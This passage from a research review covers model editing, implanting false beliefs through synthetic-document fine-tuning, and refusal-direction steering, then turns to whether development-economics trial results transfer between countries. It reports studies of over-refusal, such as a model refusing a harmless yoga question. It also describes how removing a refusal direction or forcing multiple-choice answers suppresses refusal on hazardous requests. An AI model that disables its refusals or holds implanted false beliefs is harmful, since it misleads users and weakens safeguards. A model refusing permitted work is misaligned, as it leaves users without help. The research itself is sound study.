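| Let the model decide when to stop | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

For every method except GRACE, the largest drop comes from leaving the model to stop on its own. ROME loses 0.227 from this and 0.079 from continuing from its own tokens. The order matters here too, since without the instruction ROME loses 0.476 from stopping on its own and only 0.018 from continuing from its own tokens. The instruction therefore seems to help the model end its answer.

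GRACE fails after a much smaller change to the prompt. Adding only the instruction "Please answer the question:" and the labels "Q:" and "A:" cut its score by more than half. GRACE looks up edits by comparing the prompt's activations with stored ones, and the added words probably move the activations too far away to match.

The scores in the last row may be too low. When the edited models kept generating text after the answer, they often repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. The judge's instructions count a repeated answer as wrong, but a user who reads "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times has still learned who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. For such a user, ROME's success rate is between 0.556 and 0.783. Someone who passes the model's output straight to another program might still count repeated answers as wrong.

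### Many edits to the same model

A company that keeps a model up to date by editing it would make many edits. Each new edit changes the weights that earlier edits relied on, so a result for one edit in a fresh model may not hold after many edits.

Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another. Under realistic scoring, ROME and MEMIT then answered at most 0.2 percent of the edited questions correctly in any of the three models. The stricter scoring doesn't explain this collapse, since ROME scored only 0.114 in Llama 2 even under the usual lenient scoring. FT-M still answered 53 percent correctly in Llama 2, but its locality fell to 0.072, so the model had lost most of its other answers. GRACE left unrelated answers unchanged but learned hardly any of the edits.

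MEMIT did better when it wrote all 1,000 facts in a single batch, but no combination of method and batch size reached 30 percent in the Llama 3 tests. In a smaller test with five batches of 20 edits, the first batch worked well at first but became less effective with each new batch, and later batches were less effective from the start.

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested much longer sequences of edits in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They built WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 question-answer pairs, from changes between February and July 2024 snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts. The facts are real, but GPT-3.5 wrote the questions, so the questions may differ from what users ask. Other tests rephrase the questions, put them in the voice of a persona such as a pirate or a detective, or check similar facts that should stay the same.

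In Llama 2 7B, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE, a method designed for long sequences of updates, lasted longer, but its accuracy fell to that of the unedited model within 10,000 updates.

Two simpler approaches did better. One was retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged. The system stores every updated question with its answer, finds the two stored entries most similar to a new question and adds them to the prompt. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was almost perfect on the original questions, which it only had to look up, 79 percent on rephrased questions and 66 percent on persona questions. Retrieval at most doubled answering time. Accuracy on rephrased versions of older updates declined as the store filled up, because similar entries interfered.

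The other approach was fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning alone worked for about the first 100,000 updates and then declined. After that point, blending the newly trained weights with the earlier ones after each period worked better, and the model kept learning new facts through the whole sequence. Blending was the best tested option at that scale among those that don't increase answering time.

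### Facts that follow from an edit

If a model is edited to say the Space Needle is in Paris, it should also say the Space Needle is in France. One changed fact can imply many others, and editing one key does not rewrite them. MQuAKE (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) and RippleEdits (Cohen and colleagues, 2023 preprint) made such implied facts a standard test. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes both benchmarks as tests of whether a local change spreads to related facts or multi-step questions. Joshi and colleagues count the failures on RippleEdits as failures of transport.

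Retrieval doesn't solve this problem by itself. WikiBigEdit includes two-step questions built from pairs of updated facts. For example, one fact is that the podcast is named after the iPod, and the other is that Apple makes the iPod. The question asks who makes the product the podcast is named after. Because it doesn't mention the iPod, the search has little to match with the second fact. Thede and colleagues found that the search retrieved both facts for only 10 percent of questions. Even when it did, the models answered about as well as they did with the first fact alone. Overall accuracy on two-step questions stayed close to its level before the updates.

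Better search would fix only the first of these failures, because the models also need to combine the facts. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) suggests that training can help. Its system works with a store of structured facts. After the researchers replaced the facts behind 100 or 356 test questions, the system, without retraining, still answered multi-step questions much better than a rival search-based system. The failure in WikiBigEdit may therefore come from pairing a simple search with untrained models, not from keeping facts outside the weights.

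Some newer weight editors are also designed for multi-step questions. *ACE* (2025) edits the steps through which the model recalls a chain of facts. In the paper's test, masking the edit to the final step left the activations for the intermediate subject intact but removed the final answer. This suggests that the edit works through the chain and not only by inserting the answer at the end.

When a model reasons in text before answering, an edit can change its reasoning as well as the fact. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared the reasoning steps on 300 MQuAKE questions before and after editing, with MEMIT and with methods that put the new fact in the prompt. Ideally, replacing one fact would leave the reasoning plan unchanged, giving a similarity of 1.00, but no method exceeded 0.65. A low similarity doesn't necessarily mean a wrong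 answer, because a different plan can still reach the right one.

The usual scores miss such changes because they cover only the final answer. *CRANE* (2026) makes this criticism for reasoning models that handle both images and text. It identifies three ways editors built for direct answers fail on these models, and adds a judge that reads the full reasoning. Its own method retrieves edits from outside the model instead of changing the weights for each fact.

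### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

Another way to change a fact is to train the model on thousands of machine-written documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that are written as if the new fact were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME and MEMIT. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) still treats AlphaEdit as one of three representative editors for long sequences of edits, along with RLEdit and UltraEdit.

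Slocum and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time, ranging from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. For each fact they used 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. One fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested whether the model used it in contexts unlike the training documents:

- in a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven
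- in a question about consequences, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery
- in a rough estimate, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens

The models fine-tuned on documents used most of the facts in all three settings, apart from some of the most implausible ones. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact, but it didn't carry over to these tasks. Prompting worked about as well as fine-tuning on documents in these settings, but it failed when the researchers challenged the model. Most of the fine-tuned models kept the false fact when told to reason from first principles and through a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions.

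The comparison puts AlphaEdit at some disadvantage because it edits single statements. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant a whole story with background and consequences, so they had to break it into single claims in AlphaEdit's format, though they tried several variants and report the best. In their experiments, fine-tuning on paraphrases of the story generalised less well than fine-tuning on diverse documents. This suggests that documents transfer better because a wide range of them is more likely to include something like the target.

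Longer reasoning didn't undo the edits either. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, and varied how much it wrote before answering, up to 1,200 tokens. The amount made almost no difference. Beyond 1,200 tokens the model only repeated itself, so the test is weak evidence about models that can reason productively for much longer.

The results were less consistent for facts that contradict basic science. The model edited to include the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but labelled it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

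In practice, a model may recall a new fact but not use it. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that models recalled implanted facts when asked directly, but the facts often had no effect on later tasks. Slocum and colleagues could have missed some cases like this because they left out replies that didn't clearly favour either the true or the false fact.

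The Apollo researchers got better results by making the documents resemble the task. If the model must rewrite TypeScript code, for example, a document about what European regulators require in TypeScript works better than one about regulators' general preference for defensive programming. Putting the test prompts themselves in front of the documents helped most, but some models then stopped behaving like chat assistants. Because resemblance matters this much, an edit's success on a task similar to the documents is weak evidence that it will work on other tasks. Steering vectors for chain of thought, by contrast, worked about equally well whatever data researchers had fitted them on.

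Fine-tuning on documents has side effects that the usual locality tests would miss. Between 2 and 10 percent of gpt-oss-120b's replies trailed off into random tokens or text resembling the training documents, while Kimi K2.5 almost never did this. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that training Qwen3 8B on a single false fact made it worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river, though its scores on three general benchmarks stayed about the same.

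Their own method avoids a separate training run for each fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. To give the model a new fact, they put it in the tag. They counted a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about new facts, the success rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

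However, the same program generated the training facts and the test facts. On false facts from two public datasets, success also rose with the number of training facts but stayed lower. Sutradhar and Roger found that their model abandoned its facts more easily under pressure than models trained on one fact each.

Training on documents thus generalizes a fact to new contexts better than ROME or AlphaEdit, but researchers have mostly tested it on a few invented facts. Slocum and colleagues put at most 40 facts into one model. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents per fact for their single-fact models. At that rate, the half-million updates in WikiBigEdit would require about five billion documents, though true facts that contradict nothing the model has learned may need far fewer.

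## Refusal interventions across languages, formats and kinds of harm

A model edit changes one fact, but a refusal intervention has to work on every kind of harmful request in every language, including many requests missing from the usual testbeds.

### One direction in thirteen models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they computed one direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Removing it made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous because the poses strain the body.

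Refusal in these models thus depended largely on a single direction. The result did not show whether a different list of requests would give the same direction, or whether a direction fitted in English would work in other languages.

### Transfer between languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated the English lists into 13 languages for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 572 harmful prompts in each language. Without steering, the models complied with at most 10 percent of the prompts in English and at most 29 percent in every other language except Yoruba, where they complied with 57 to 83 percent.

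Adding the refusal direction computed in English to Gemma lowered compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba. Directions computed in German and Thai worked about as well. Removing a direction computed in one language weakened refusal in the others too. Wang and colleagues conclude that the direction is shared among "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests.

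Yoruba was their only example of a language without reliable refusal. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which have little text for training models. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 14B complied with harmful prompts before and after she added the English refusal direction.

| Language | Without steering | With the English direction | Share of compliance removed |
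|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 96% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 53% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 53% |

Whether the direction transferred poorly to Bashkir and Tajik depends on how the drop in compliance is measured. Compliance fell by 47 and 49 percentage points, about twice as much as in Belarusian, because it started higher. As a share of the original rate, the drop was much smaller than in Belarusian and close to the 52 percent reduction for Yoruba in Gemma. By either measure, the model remained poorly protected in Bashkir and Tajik, because it still complied with two in five harmful requests.

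In both studies, an English refusal direction worked well in languages where the model already tended to refuse and only partly in languages where it didn't. Wang and colleagues found roughly parallel directions across languages, but Ivanova found a direction parallel to English only for Belarusian at the layer she compared. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, though the two were more similar at later layers.

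She also found that directions computed in Bashkir or Tajik were too weak or noisy to remove refusal reliably in any language, including their own. This is probably because the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests barely differ in these languages. On a measure of how cleanly the two groups separate, where 1 is best, English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05.

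Wang and colleagues also attribute weak refusal outside English to poor separation, but their separation scores don't fit this explanation well. In Llama, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 against 0.22), although the model complied with 83 percent of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 4 percent in German. Ivanova's results fit better, but they come from one model and from machine translations that she checked through related languages.

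All these compliance rates are for harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, also tested harmless prompts in some models. He added an English direction to strengthen refusal in four Nigerian languages:

- In Llama 3.1 70B, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 96 to 100 percentage points, but he did not measure refusals of harmless ones.
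- In Llama 3 8B, they rose by about 80 points, but the model also refused 98 to 100 percent of harmless prompts.
- In Qwen2.5 7B, the same strength raised refusals by about 50 points in both Igala and Hausa. The model then refused 6 percent of harmless prompts in Igala and 50 percent in Hausa.

In the smaller models, many of the replies counted as refusals expressed uncertainty about the language. In Arabic, steering mostly reduced refusals, which Faruna attributes to a mismatch between the English and Arabic representations. He reports that unsteered Qwen2.5 7B refused only 11 percent of harmful Arabic prompts, but Wang and colleagues found that it complied with only 16 percent. The studies must differ in their prompts or in how they count refusals, so their Arabic results are hard to compare.

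### Different lists give different directions

Joad and colleagues computed directions from eleven lists of requests. Some lists had requests that are harmful or break content policies. Others had requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. One had harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. The directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

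They then added each direction to three models and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model handled half of each correctly. Most directions raised the refusal rate above 90 percent on both kinds of prompt. Overall accuracy stayed close to 50 percent because the models lost about as many correct answers as they gained correct refusals. The direction for incomplete requests was weaker and had almost no effect in Qwen 7B.

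Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as a single control for how often the model refuses. Differences between directions are hard to see when refusal rates are near 100 percent, but the same trade-off appeared at lower strengths. When they removed directions instead, one fitted on a mixture of all eleven lists weakened refusal more broadly than those fitted on a single list, which left many refusals in place.

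The directions did change the kind of refusal. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the directions from safety lists produced warnings about harm or illegality. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) measured this in Gemma 2 9B by adding a direction fitted on harmful requests while the model responded to ten questions about itself, such as a request to reveal its safety guidelines. The model still mostly declined, but words about harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions, the rate was 1.1 to 2.2.

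In the opposite test, a direction fitted on questions about the model raised the frequency of phrases such as "as a language model" from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens in replies to harmful requests. Khindkar and Povarova call this effect about ten times weaker than the reverse effect, but the increases differ only about threefold (7.8 against 2.5). The two word lists also differ, so the comparison is rough.

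Steering with a direction fitted on one list of harmful requests may therefore increase refusals of every kind, while the model explains them with the reasons that apply to that list. If a user forgets to attach a document, the model might call the request dangerous instead of asking for the document, and a test that only counts refusals would not detect the mistake.

Some prompt lists also capture more of what refusals have in common. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 matched sets of prompts to compare refusals for safety with refusals for lack of knowledge. For example, a model should decline to give a real private person's phone number for safety reasons, and an invented person's because no such number exists. Classifiers trained to recognise safety refusals from activations were 80 to 86 percent accurate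 on knowledge refusals. Classifiers trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50 percent. These classifiers read activations without changing them, so steering may not show the same asymmetry.

### Multiple-choice questions suppress refusal

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, posed the same questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with four answer options and with none. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B almost never refused the multiple-choice version. This held even for questions Llama had refused in most of ten open-ended attempts, and Llama chose the right option about as often on those as on questions it never refused.

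The main cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form, its probability of beginning a refusal was about 0.5 when it saw the options without this instruction and about 0.05 when the instruction was included. Epifantsev and colleagues measured this by the probability that the first word was "I". This measure is crude in general but works well here, because "I" began 99.5 percent of Llama's open-ended refusals and only 1.7 percent of its other replies.

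The activations also changed. In Llama, their cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.12 for open questions that the model usually refused, 0.04 for the multiple-choice versions, and 0.03 for ordinary harmless prompts. Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that choosing a letter competes with refusing. Disabling ten attention heads that favour answer letters raised the probability of refusal from below 0.01 to about 0.05, which closed only a small part of the gap between the two formats. The same test in Qwen did not restore refusal.

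A multiple-choice test can therefore suppress the behaviour that a refusal intervention is meant to change. This might help explain why Panickssery and colleagues' refusal vector worked when the model chose answer letters but not when it wrote free text. Picking a letter that stands for a refusal may involve little of the process that produces a written refusal.

Format also affects safety scores that don't depend on refusal. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on questions about social bias and rated 94.3 percent of multiple-choice answers as safe, compared with 99.2 percent of open-ended ones. Some of that gap could come from the grading, because a language model judged the open-ended answers but not the multiple-choice ones.

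### What stronger refusal costs on harmless requests

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini safer by amplifying a single feature, which they found from the model's refusal of one harmful request. The table compares two amplification strengths against a system prompt that asks the model to consider safety. Refusal rates are for prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset. The last two columns show accuracy on exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

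| Intervention | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature, moderate | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature, strong | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The gain in safety carried over from one request to many kinds of harm, but so did the drawbacks. Refusal of harmless requests rose more than refusal of unsafe ones. The model also lost accuracy on exam and mathematics questions, and since it refused none of them, something other than refusal caused the loss. The strong setting lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 56 to 33 percent, while the system prompt lowered it to 29 percent.

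Later methods try to reduce compliance with harmful requests without reducing answers to harmless ones. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, optimised a vector to act like a refusal vector on harmful prompts and to change little on harmless ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, the ordinary refusal vector lowered compliance with harmful requests from 32.5 to 14.1 percent, but also lowered full answers to harmless requests from 56.3 to 38.4 percent. The optimised vector raised full answers to 61.3 percent, but harmful compliance rose back to 27.5 percent, erasing nearly three-quarters of the safety gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the optimised vector erased half of the gain.

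Lee and colleagues proposed another approach, adding the refusal vector only when a detector flags the input as harmful. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that steering every prompt made a model refuse 86 percent of harmless requests. With a detector, it refused 12 percent, the same as without steering. But those requests came from XSTest, a list of harmless requests that sound harmful, and the detector had been trained on data from the same list. On a new list, OR-Bench-hard, the model steered with the detector refused 46.3 percent of requests, and the detector wrongly flagged 21 percent as harmful. The model would probably have refused some of these requests without steering. Still, the result shows that a detector needs testing on new inputs as much as a vector does.

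*AlphaSteer* (2025) makes the added vector depend on the input, so that it is close to zero for a sample of harmless prompts. It stays close to zero for new harmless prompts only if their activations resemble those of the sample.

Test lists of harmless requests also disagree with each other. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generated a new set of borderline requests and checked whether existing lists ranked models in the same order. OR-Bench mostly did (rank correlation 0.60), but XSTest did not (−0.16). However, according to *ORFuzz* (2025), users judged about half of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless requests to be toxic, including one about expressing controversial opinions online without being detected. A refusal that OR-Bench counts as needless may therefore seem reasonable to many people. Both lists consist of borderline requests, so neither predicts how often a model would refuse ordinary users.

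Vectors for other traits can also raise or lower refusal rates. *IDEEA* (2026) found that an earlier method for making Llama 2 7B more truthful raised refusals to 31 percent of all answers. The truthfulness score still improved because the judge counted replies such as "I have no comment" as true. Aravindan and colleagues found that a vector that made Qwen2.5 7B more willing to accept correction raised its compliance with harmful requests from 28.7 to 45.0 percent.

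### Reducing needless refusal

Making a model refuse fewer harmless requests may weaken its refusals in general. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that steering audio models this way could also make them refuse fewer harmful requests. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025) reports a method that reduced needless refusals while keeping safety scores at their original level, so the trade-off may be avoidable, although the evidence so far comes from lists of test prompts.

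Training can also change what models refuse. Models can learn to refuse in response to harmless features that often occur in harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) trained models to answer harmless requests containing these features, which substantially reduced needless refusals while keeping strong defences against attacks. This fits the overlap condition because the training examples contained the features that caused the refusals, which generic harmless text might have lacked.

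### Why broad transfer also helps attackers

When a refusal direction works across languages, a company that runs its own model can fit it in English and use it to strengthen refusal in languages for which it has no labelled data. The effect is weakest, though, in some of the languages where refusal most needs strengthening. Users can't remove the intervention because they have no access to the weights or activations.

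Anyone can download and change an open-weight model. When languages share a refusal direction, a single change can weaken refusal in many of them at once. If each language and kind of harm had its own refusal mechanism, weakening one would leave the others working. Arditi and colleagues took their results as evidence that the safety training of open models is brittle, and hoped the results would inform decisions about releasing such models.

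Attackers also have an easier task than defenders. A defender must make the model refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, and the methods above rarely achieve this on new inputs. An attacker who only wants the model to stop refusing doesn't need to distinguish between the two. Adding a vector to strengthen refusal doesn't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone running a downloaded copy can leave the vector out.

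A refusal vector that works broadly within one model may not work on another. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a refusal vector from a model that generates text by filling in masked words had no measurable effect on Llama 3 8B. This lack of transfer offers little protection, since anyone with a model's weights can compute a refusal vector for that model. Developers who release weights therefore can't rely on refusal alone to prevent misuse, even if it works well in every language they test.

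## What development economics found about moving trial results

Development economists have argued for well over a decade about whether results from one setting hold in another. Many of them test social programmes in poor countries with randomised trials. They might use a lottery to give an extra teacher to half of a group of schools, then compare pupils' test scores a year later. Because the lottery decides which schools get the teacher, the comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's effect in those schools. But governments and donors want to use that estimate in other schools.

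In 2008 the economists Banerjee and He proposed that the World Bank lend only for programmes that a rigorous study had shown to work, and they listed programmes that qualified. *Context Matters for Size* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2013) examined one item on the list, smaller school classes, for which the evidence came from primary schools in Israel.

### A clean estimate from the wrong place

Suppose a government wants to know how class size affects its own pupils. It could compare test scores in its large and small classes, but that comparison is probably biased, for example because schools put weaker pupils in smaller classes. Or it could import the result of a foreign trial, which is free of that bias but describes other pupils. Pritchett and Sandefur compare the two by mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true effect in the government's own schools:

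- Local comparison: MSE(β̃ₖ) = Var(β̃ₖ) + (β̃ₖ − βₖ)²
- Imported trial: MSE(β̂ⱼ) = Var(β̂ⱼ) + Var(β)

Here k is the government's own country and j is the country of the trial. βₖ is the true effect in the government's country, β̃ₖ is the estimate from the local comparison, and β̂ⱼ is the result of the foreign trial. The first term on each line is sampling noise, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second term, which doesn't shrink, is the squared bias for the local comparison and the variance of the true effect across countries for the foreign trial. With large samples, the foreign trial is therefore the better estimate of βₖ only if that variance is smaller than the squared bias.

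The second formula slightly understates the error from using an imported trial. It gives roughly the right error for an average over trials in many countries. With a single trial from a country picked at random, the variance between countries counts twice, because the source and the target each differ from the average.

Pritchett and Sandefur applied the comparison to India, using a trial as the benchmark. In that trial, a remedial teacher took the twenty weakest pupils out of class for half the day, leaving a smaller class for the rest. The results implied that adding ten pupils to a class would raise scores by 0.064 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between pupils). The table shows how far other estimates are from that figure. The Kenyan row shows the same calculation for a trial that Pritchett and Sandefur review but don't use for this purpose.

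| Guide to the effect in India | Estimated effect of ten more pupils | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of Indian classes | +0.027 | 0.0014 |
| Trial in Kenya | −0.042 to −0.064 | 0.011 to 0.016 |
| Trial in Tennessee | −0.27 | 0.112 |

The biased local comparison misses the Indian trial's estimate by 0.04 standard deviations, and the Tennessee trial misses it by 0.33. Pritchett and Sandefur warn that the number of data points behind such errors is "vanishingly small", so the exercise illustrates the argument but doesn't settle it. The benchmark is also uncertain, because the Indian estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even so, the Tennessee estimate would be the better guide only if the true Indian effect were below −0.12. The Kenyan row shows how much the error depends on which foreign trial a government uses.

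They repeat the exercise for four other bodies of evidence and conclude each time that local estimates do better. One of these comparisons, on how a year of schooling affects wages, seems to mix units. They put the error of local estimates at 0.0012 and the variance across countries at 12.25. The 12.25 is in squared percentage points, because the estimates have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The 0.0012 must be in squared proportions, because the highest benchmark estimate exceeds every local one by at least 2.8 points. In squared proportions, 12.25 becomes 0.0012, so the two errors are about equal.

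*Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development* (Pritchett, 2021) adds a larger example, on how much more pupils learn in private schools than in state schools. Under assumptions Pritchett considers plausible, a government that relied only on the rigorous studies would typically be wrong by three times as much as a government that used its own biased data. Pritchett wants governments to judge how relevant each trial is to their own case, not to ignore trials. Pritchett thought that by 2021 most economists had already given up the idea that one estimate holds everywhere.

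### Whether imported estimates are incoherent

Pritchett and Sandefur also object on logical grounds. Suppose local comparisons put the benefit of private schooling at 0.1 in one country and 0.5 in another, and a trial in a third country finds 0.3. Anyone who applies 0.3 everywhere must believe that the first comparison is 0.2 too low and the second 0.2 too high, which means that the bias varies by country while the effect stays the same. They call this incoherent because nobody has offered evidence for this pattern.

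"Incoherent" is too strong, because biases do vary. In an older study they cite, Tanzania's state secondary schools chose the best pupils by examination, while richer families in Colombia favoured private schools. Adjusting for these differences in intake changed the private schools' advantage from −0.14 to 0.75 standard deviations in Tanzania and from 0.22 to 0.42 in Colombia. If the adjusted figures are right, applying Colombia's to Tanzania would have been much more accurate than using Tanzania's raw comparison. This shows that local data can also be the worse guide, although the adjustment relies on a statistical model of who attends which school and is therefore weaker evidence than a trial.

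A government might try to improve an imported estimate by measuring the effect for each kind of person in the trial and reweighting to match its own population, as in the age example from Los Angeles and New York. Pritchett and Sandefur doubt that this helps much when the difference comes from a whole economy or its institutions. Across 128 surveys, the wage gain from a year of schooling averaged about 8 percent, but ranged from below 3 percent in countries such as Egypt to nearly 15 percent in countries such as Rwanda. Urban workers gained slightly more than rural ones on average (8.3 against 7.4 percent). But the differences between countries were larger among urban workers alone, and in a quarter of cases rural workers gained more.

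If a programme's effect depends on, for example, how a country's labour market works, a trial in one country can't show how the effect would change under a different labour market, because all its participants experience the same one. Adding participants from the same country doesn't fix this lack of overlap.

### How far effects vary between studies

The case for or against importing a trial depends on Var(β), and the economist Eva Vivalt set up a non-profit organisation, AidGrade, that collected the data to estimate it. Vivalt (2015), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation*, starts from a simple model of one person's outcome:

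Y = α + βT + δC + γTC + ε

T is 1 for people in the programme and 0 for others, C describes the context, α is the baseline, and ε is chance variation. The programme's effect is β + γC. Everyone in a study may share the same C, in which case the study measures only this sum, and the result can change in a new context even if β stays the same.

By 2019 the collection held 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme, from school meals to microfinance, and 474 of them were randomised. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2019) models a programme's true effects on a given outcome as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², which corresponds to Var(β). If μ is 0.1 and τ is 0.2, the effect is positive in 69 percent of settings and negative in the rest.

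For the median combination of programme and outcome, a prediction from other studies had the right sign 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The typical error was 2.15 times the average effect. Collins, in *Generalisability*, reports somewhat worse figures for the journal version, with the right sign 61 percent of the time and an error of about 249 percent. Sampling noise accounted for only 9 percent of the variation between results, so larger trials would not have made the results much more similar.

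Some programmes were far more predictable than others. Vivalt could infer the sign of the effect correctly at least 90 percent of the time when looking at the effect of bed nets on malaria, of conditional cash payments on school enrolment, and of text-message reminders on attendance. For microfinance and financial training, the inferred sign was right only slightly more than half the time on most outcomes.

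These figures mix differences between places with differences between programmes. Two cash programmes may pay different sums under different rules, and the papers often described such details too thinly for Vivalt to adjust for them. τ² would therefore be smaller if every site ran the same programme. Other studies do help predict a result. *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, an earlier summary by Vivalt, left out each result in turn and predicted it from the others. After a correction for noise, actual results were 0.6 to 0.7 units higher on average for each one-unit increase in the prediction, though individual results varied widely.

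Vivalt then looked for study features that explain the variation. Region mattered little, except that effects were larger in the Middle East and North Africa. For the effect of cash payments on enrolment, the best single feature reduced τ² only from 0.0010 to 0.0008. For the effect of deworming on children's weight-for-height, it reduced τ² much more, from 0.0189 to 0.0053, but with only five studies, a feature chosen for its fit will often fit by chance.

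Effects did differ by who ran the programme. In one comparison, government-run programmes had effects about 0.08 standard deviations below the reference group, while programmes run by academics or non-governmental organisations (NGOs) were only about 0.02 below it. Vivalt (2020), the journal version, reports that the difference between government and other programmes remains after controlling for sample size. A comparison across studies can't show that government management caused the smaller effects, because governments may take on different programmes or work in harder places.

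### One programme under two managers

Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2013), in *Scaling Up What Works*, tested this directly by choosing the manager at random. They studied contract teachers, whom schools hire on short contracts outside the civil service. These teachers cost less than civil servants, and a school can decline to renew a bad teacher's contract. In an earlier NGO-run trial in western Kenya, pupils with contract teachers scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than pupils with civil-service teachers. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced a national programme of the same kind.

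Bold and colleagues chose 192 schools across all eight of Kenya's provinces and sorted them into matched groups of three. In each group, the schools were assigned by lottery so that one got no extra teacher, one got a teacher through the Ministry of Education, and one got a teacher through World Vision Kenya, part of an international NGO. The teachers worked between June 2010 and October 2011, and the researchers tested about 15,000 pupils in mathematics and English before and after.

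Scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the World Vision schools, relative to schools without an extra teacher. The effect in the ministry schools was almost exactly zero. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in one of the three main analyses and only at the 10 percent level in another, so its size is uncertain.

Bold and colleagues found no sign that the NGO's programme would work differently in western Kenya than elsewhere in the country, although location is the usual worry about a trial from one region. The difference that mattered was in how the programme was run, which is where the S-node belongs in a selection diagram.

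Recruitment explains little of the gap. Similar shares of schools in the two groups found a teacher (88 percent for the ministry and 86 percent for World Vision), and adjusting for the months each teacher worked left the ministry's effect near zero. The researchers suggest several other reasons:

- Two-thirds of the ministry's teachers were friends of existing staff or of the school's management committee, almost twice the share in World Vision schools.
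- Salaries arrived about three months late under the ministry and two months late under World Vision. If late pay caused lower scores, the extra month would account for a third of the gap.
- During the trial the ministry hired 18,000 other contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union sued, went on strike and demanded permanent jobs for them. A short contract motivates a teacher only if the teacher believes that it can end.

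The evidence for these reasons is weaker than for the gap itself, because it comes from correlations within the trial. Scores rose less where teachers were paid late or felt that the union represented their interests, but friendship with staff was not linked to smaller gains. The trial also can't separate the effect of government management from that of the national programme's scale, so a ministry that hired 64 teachers quietly might have done as well as World Vision.

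### Trials that start in favourable places

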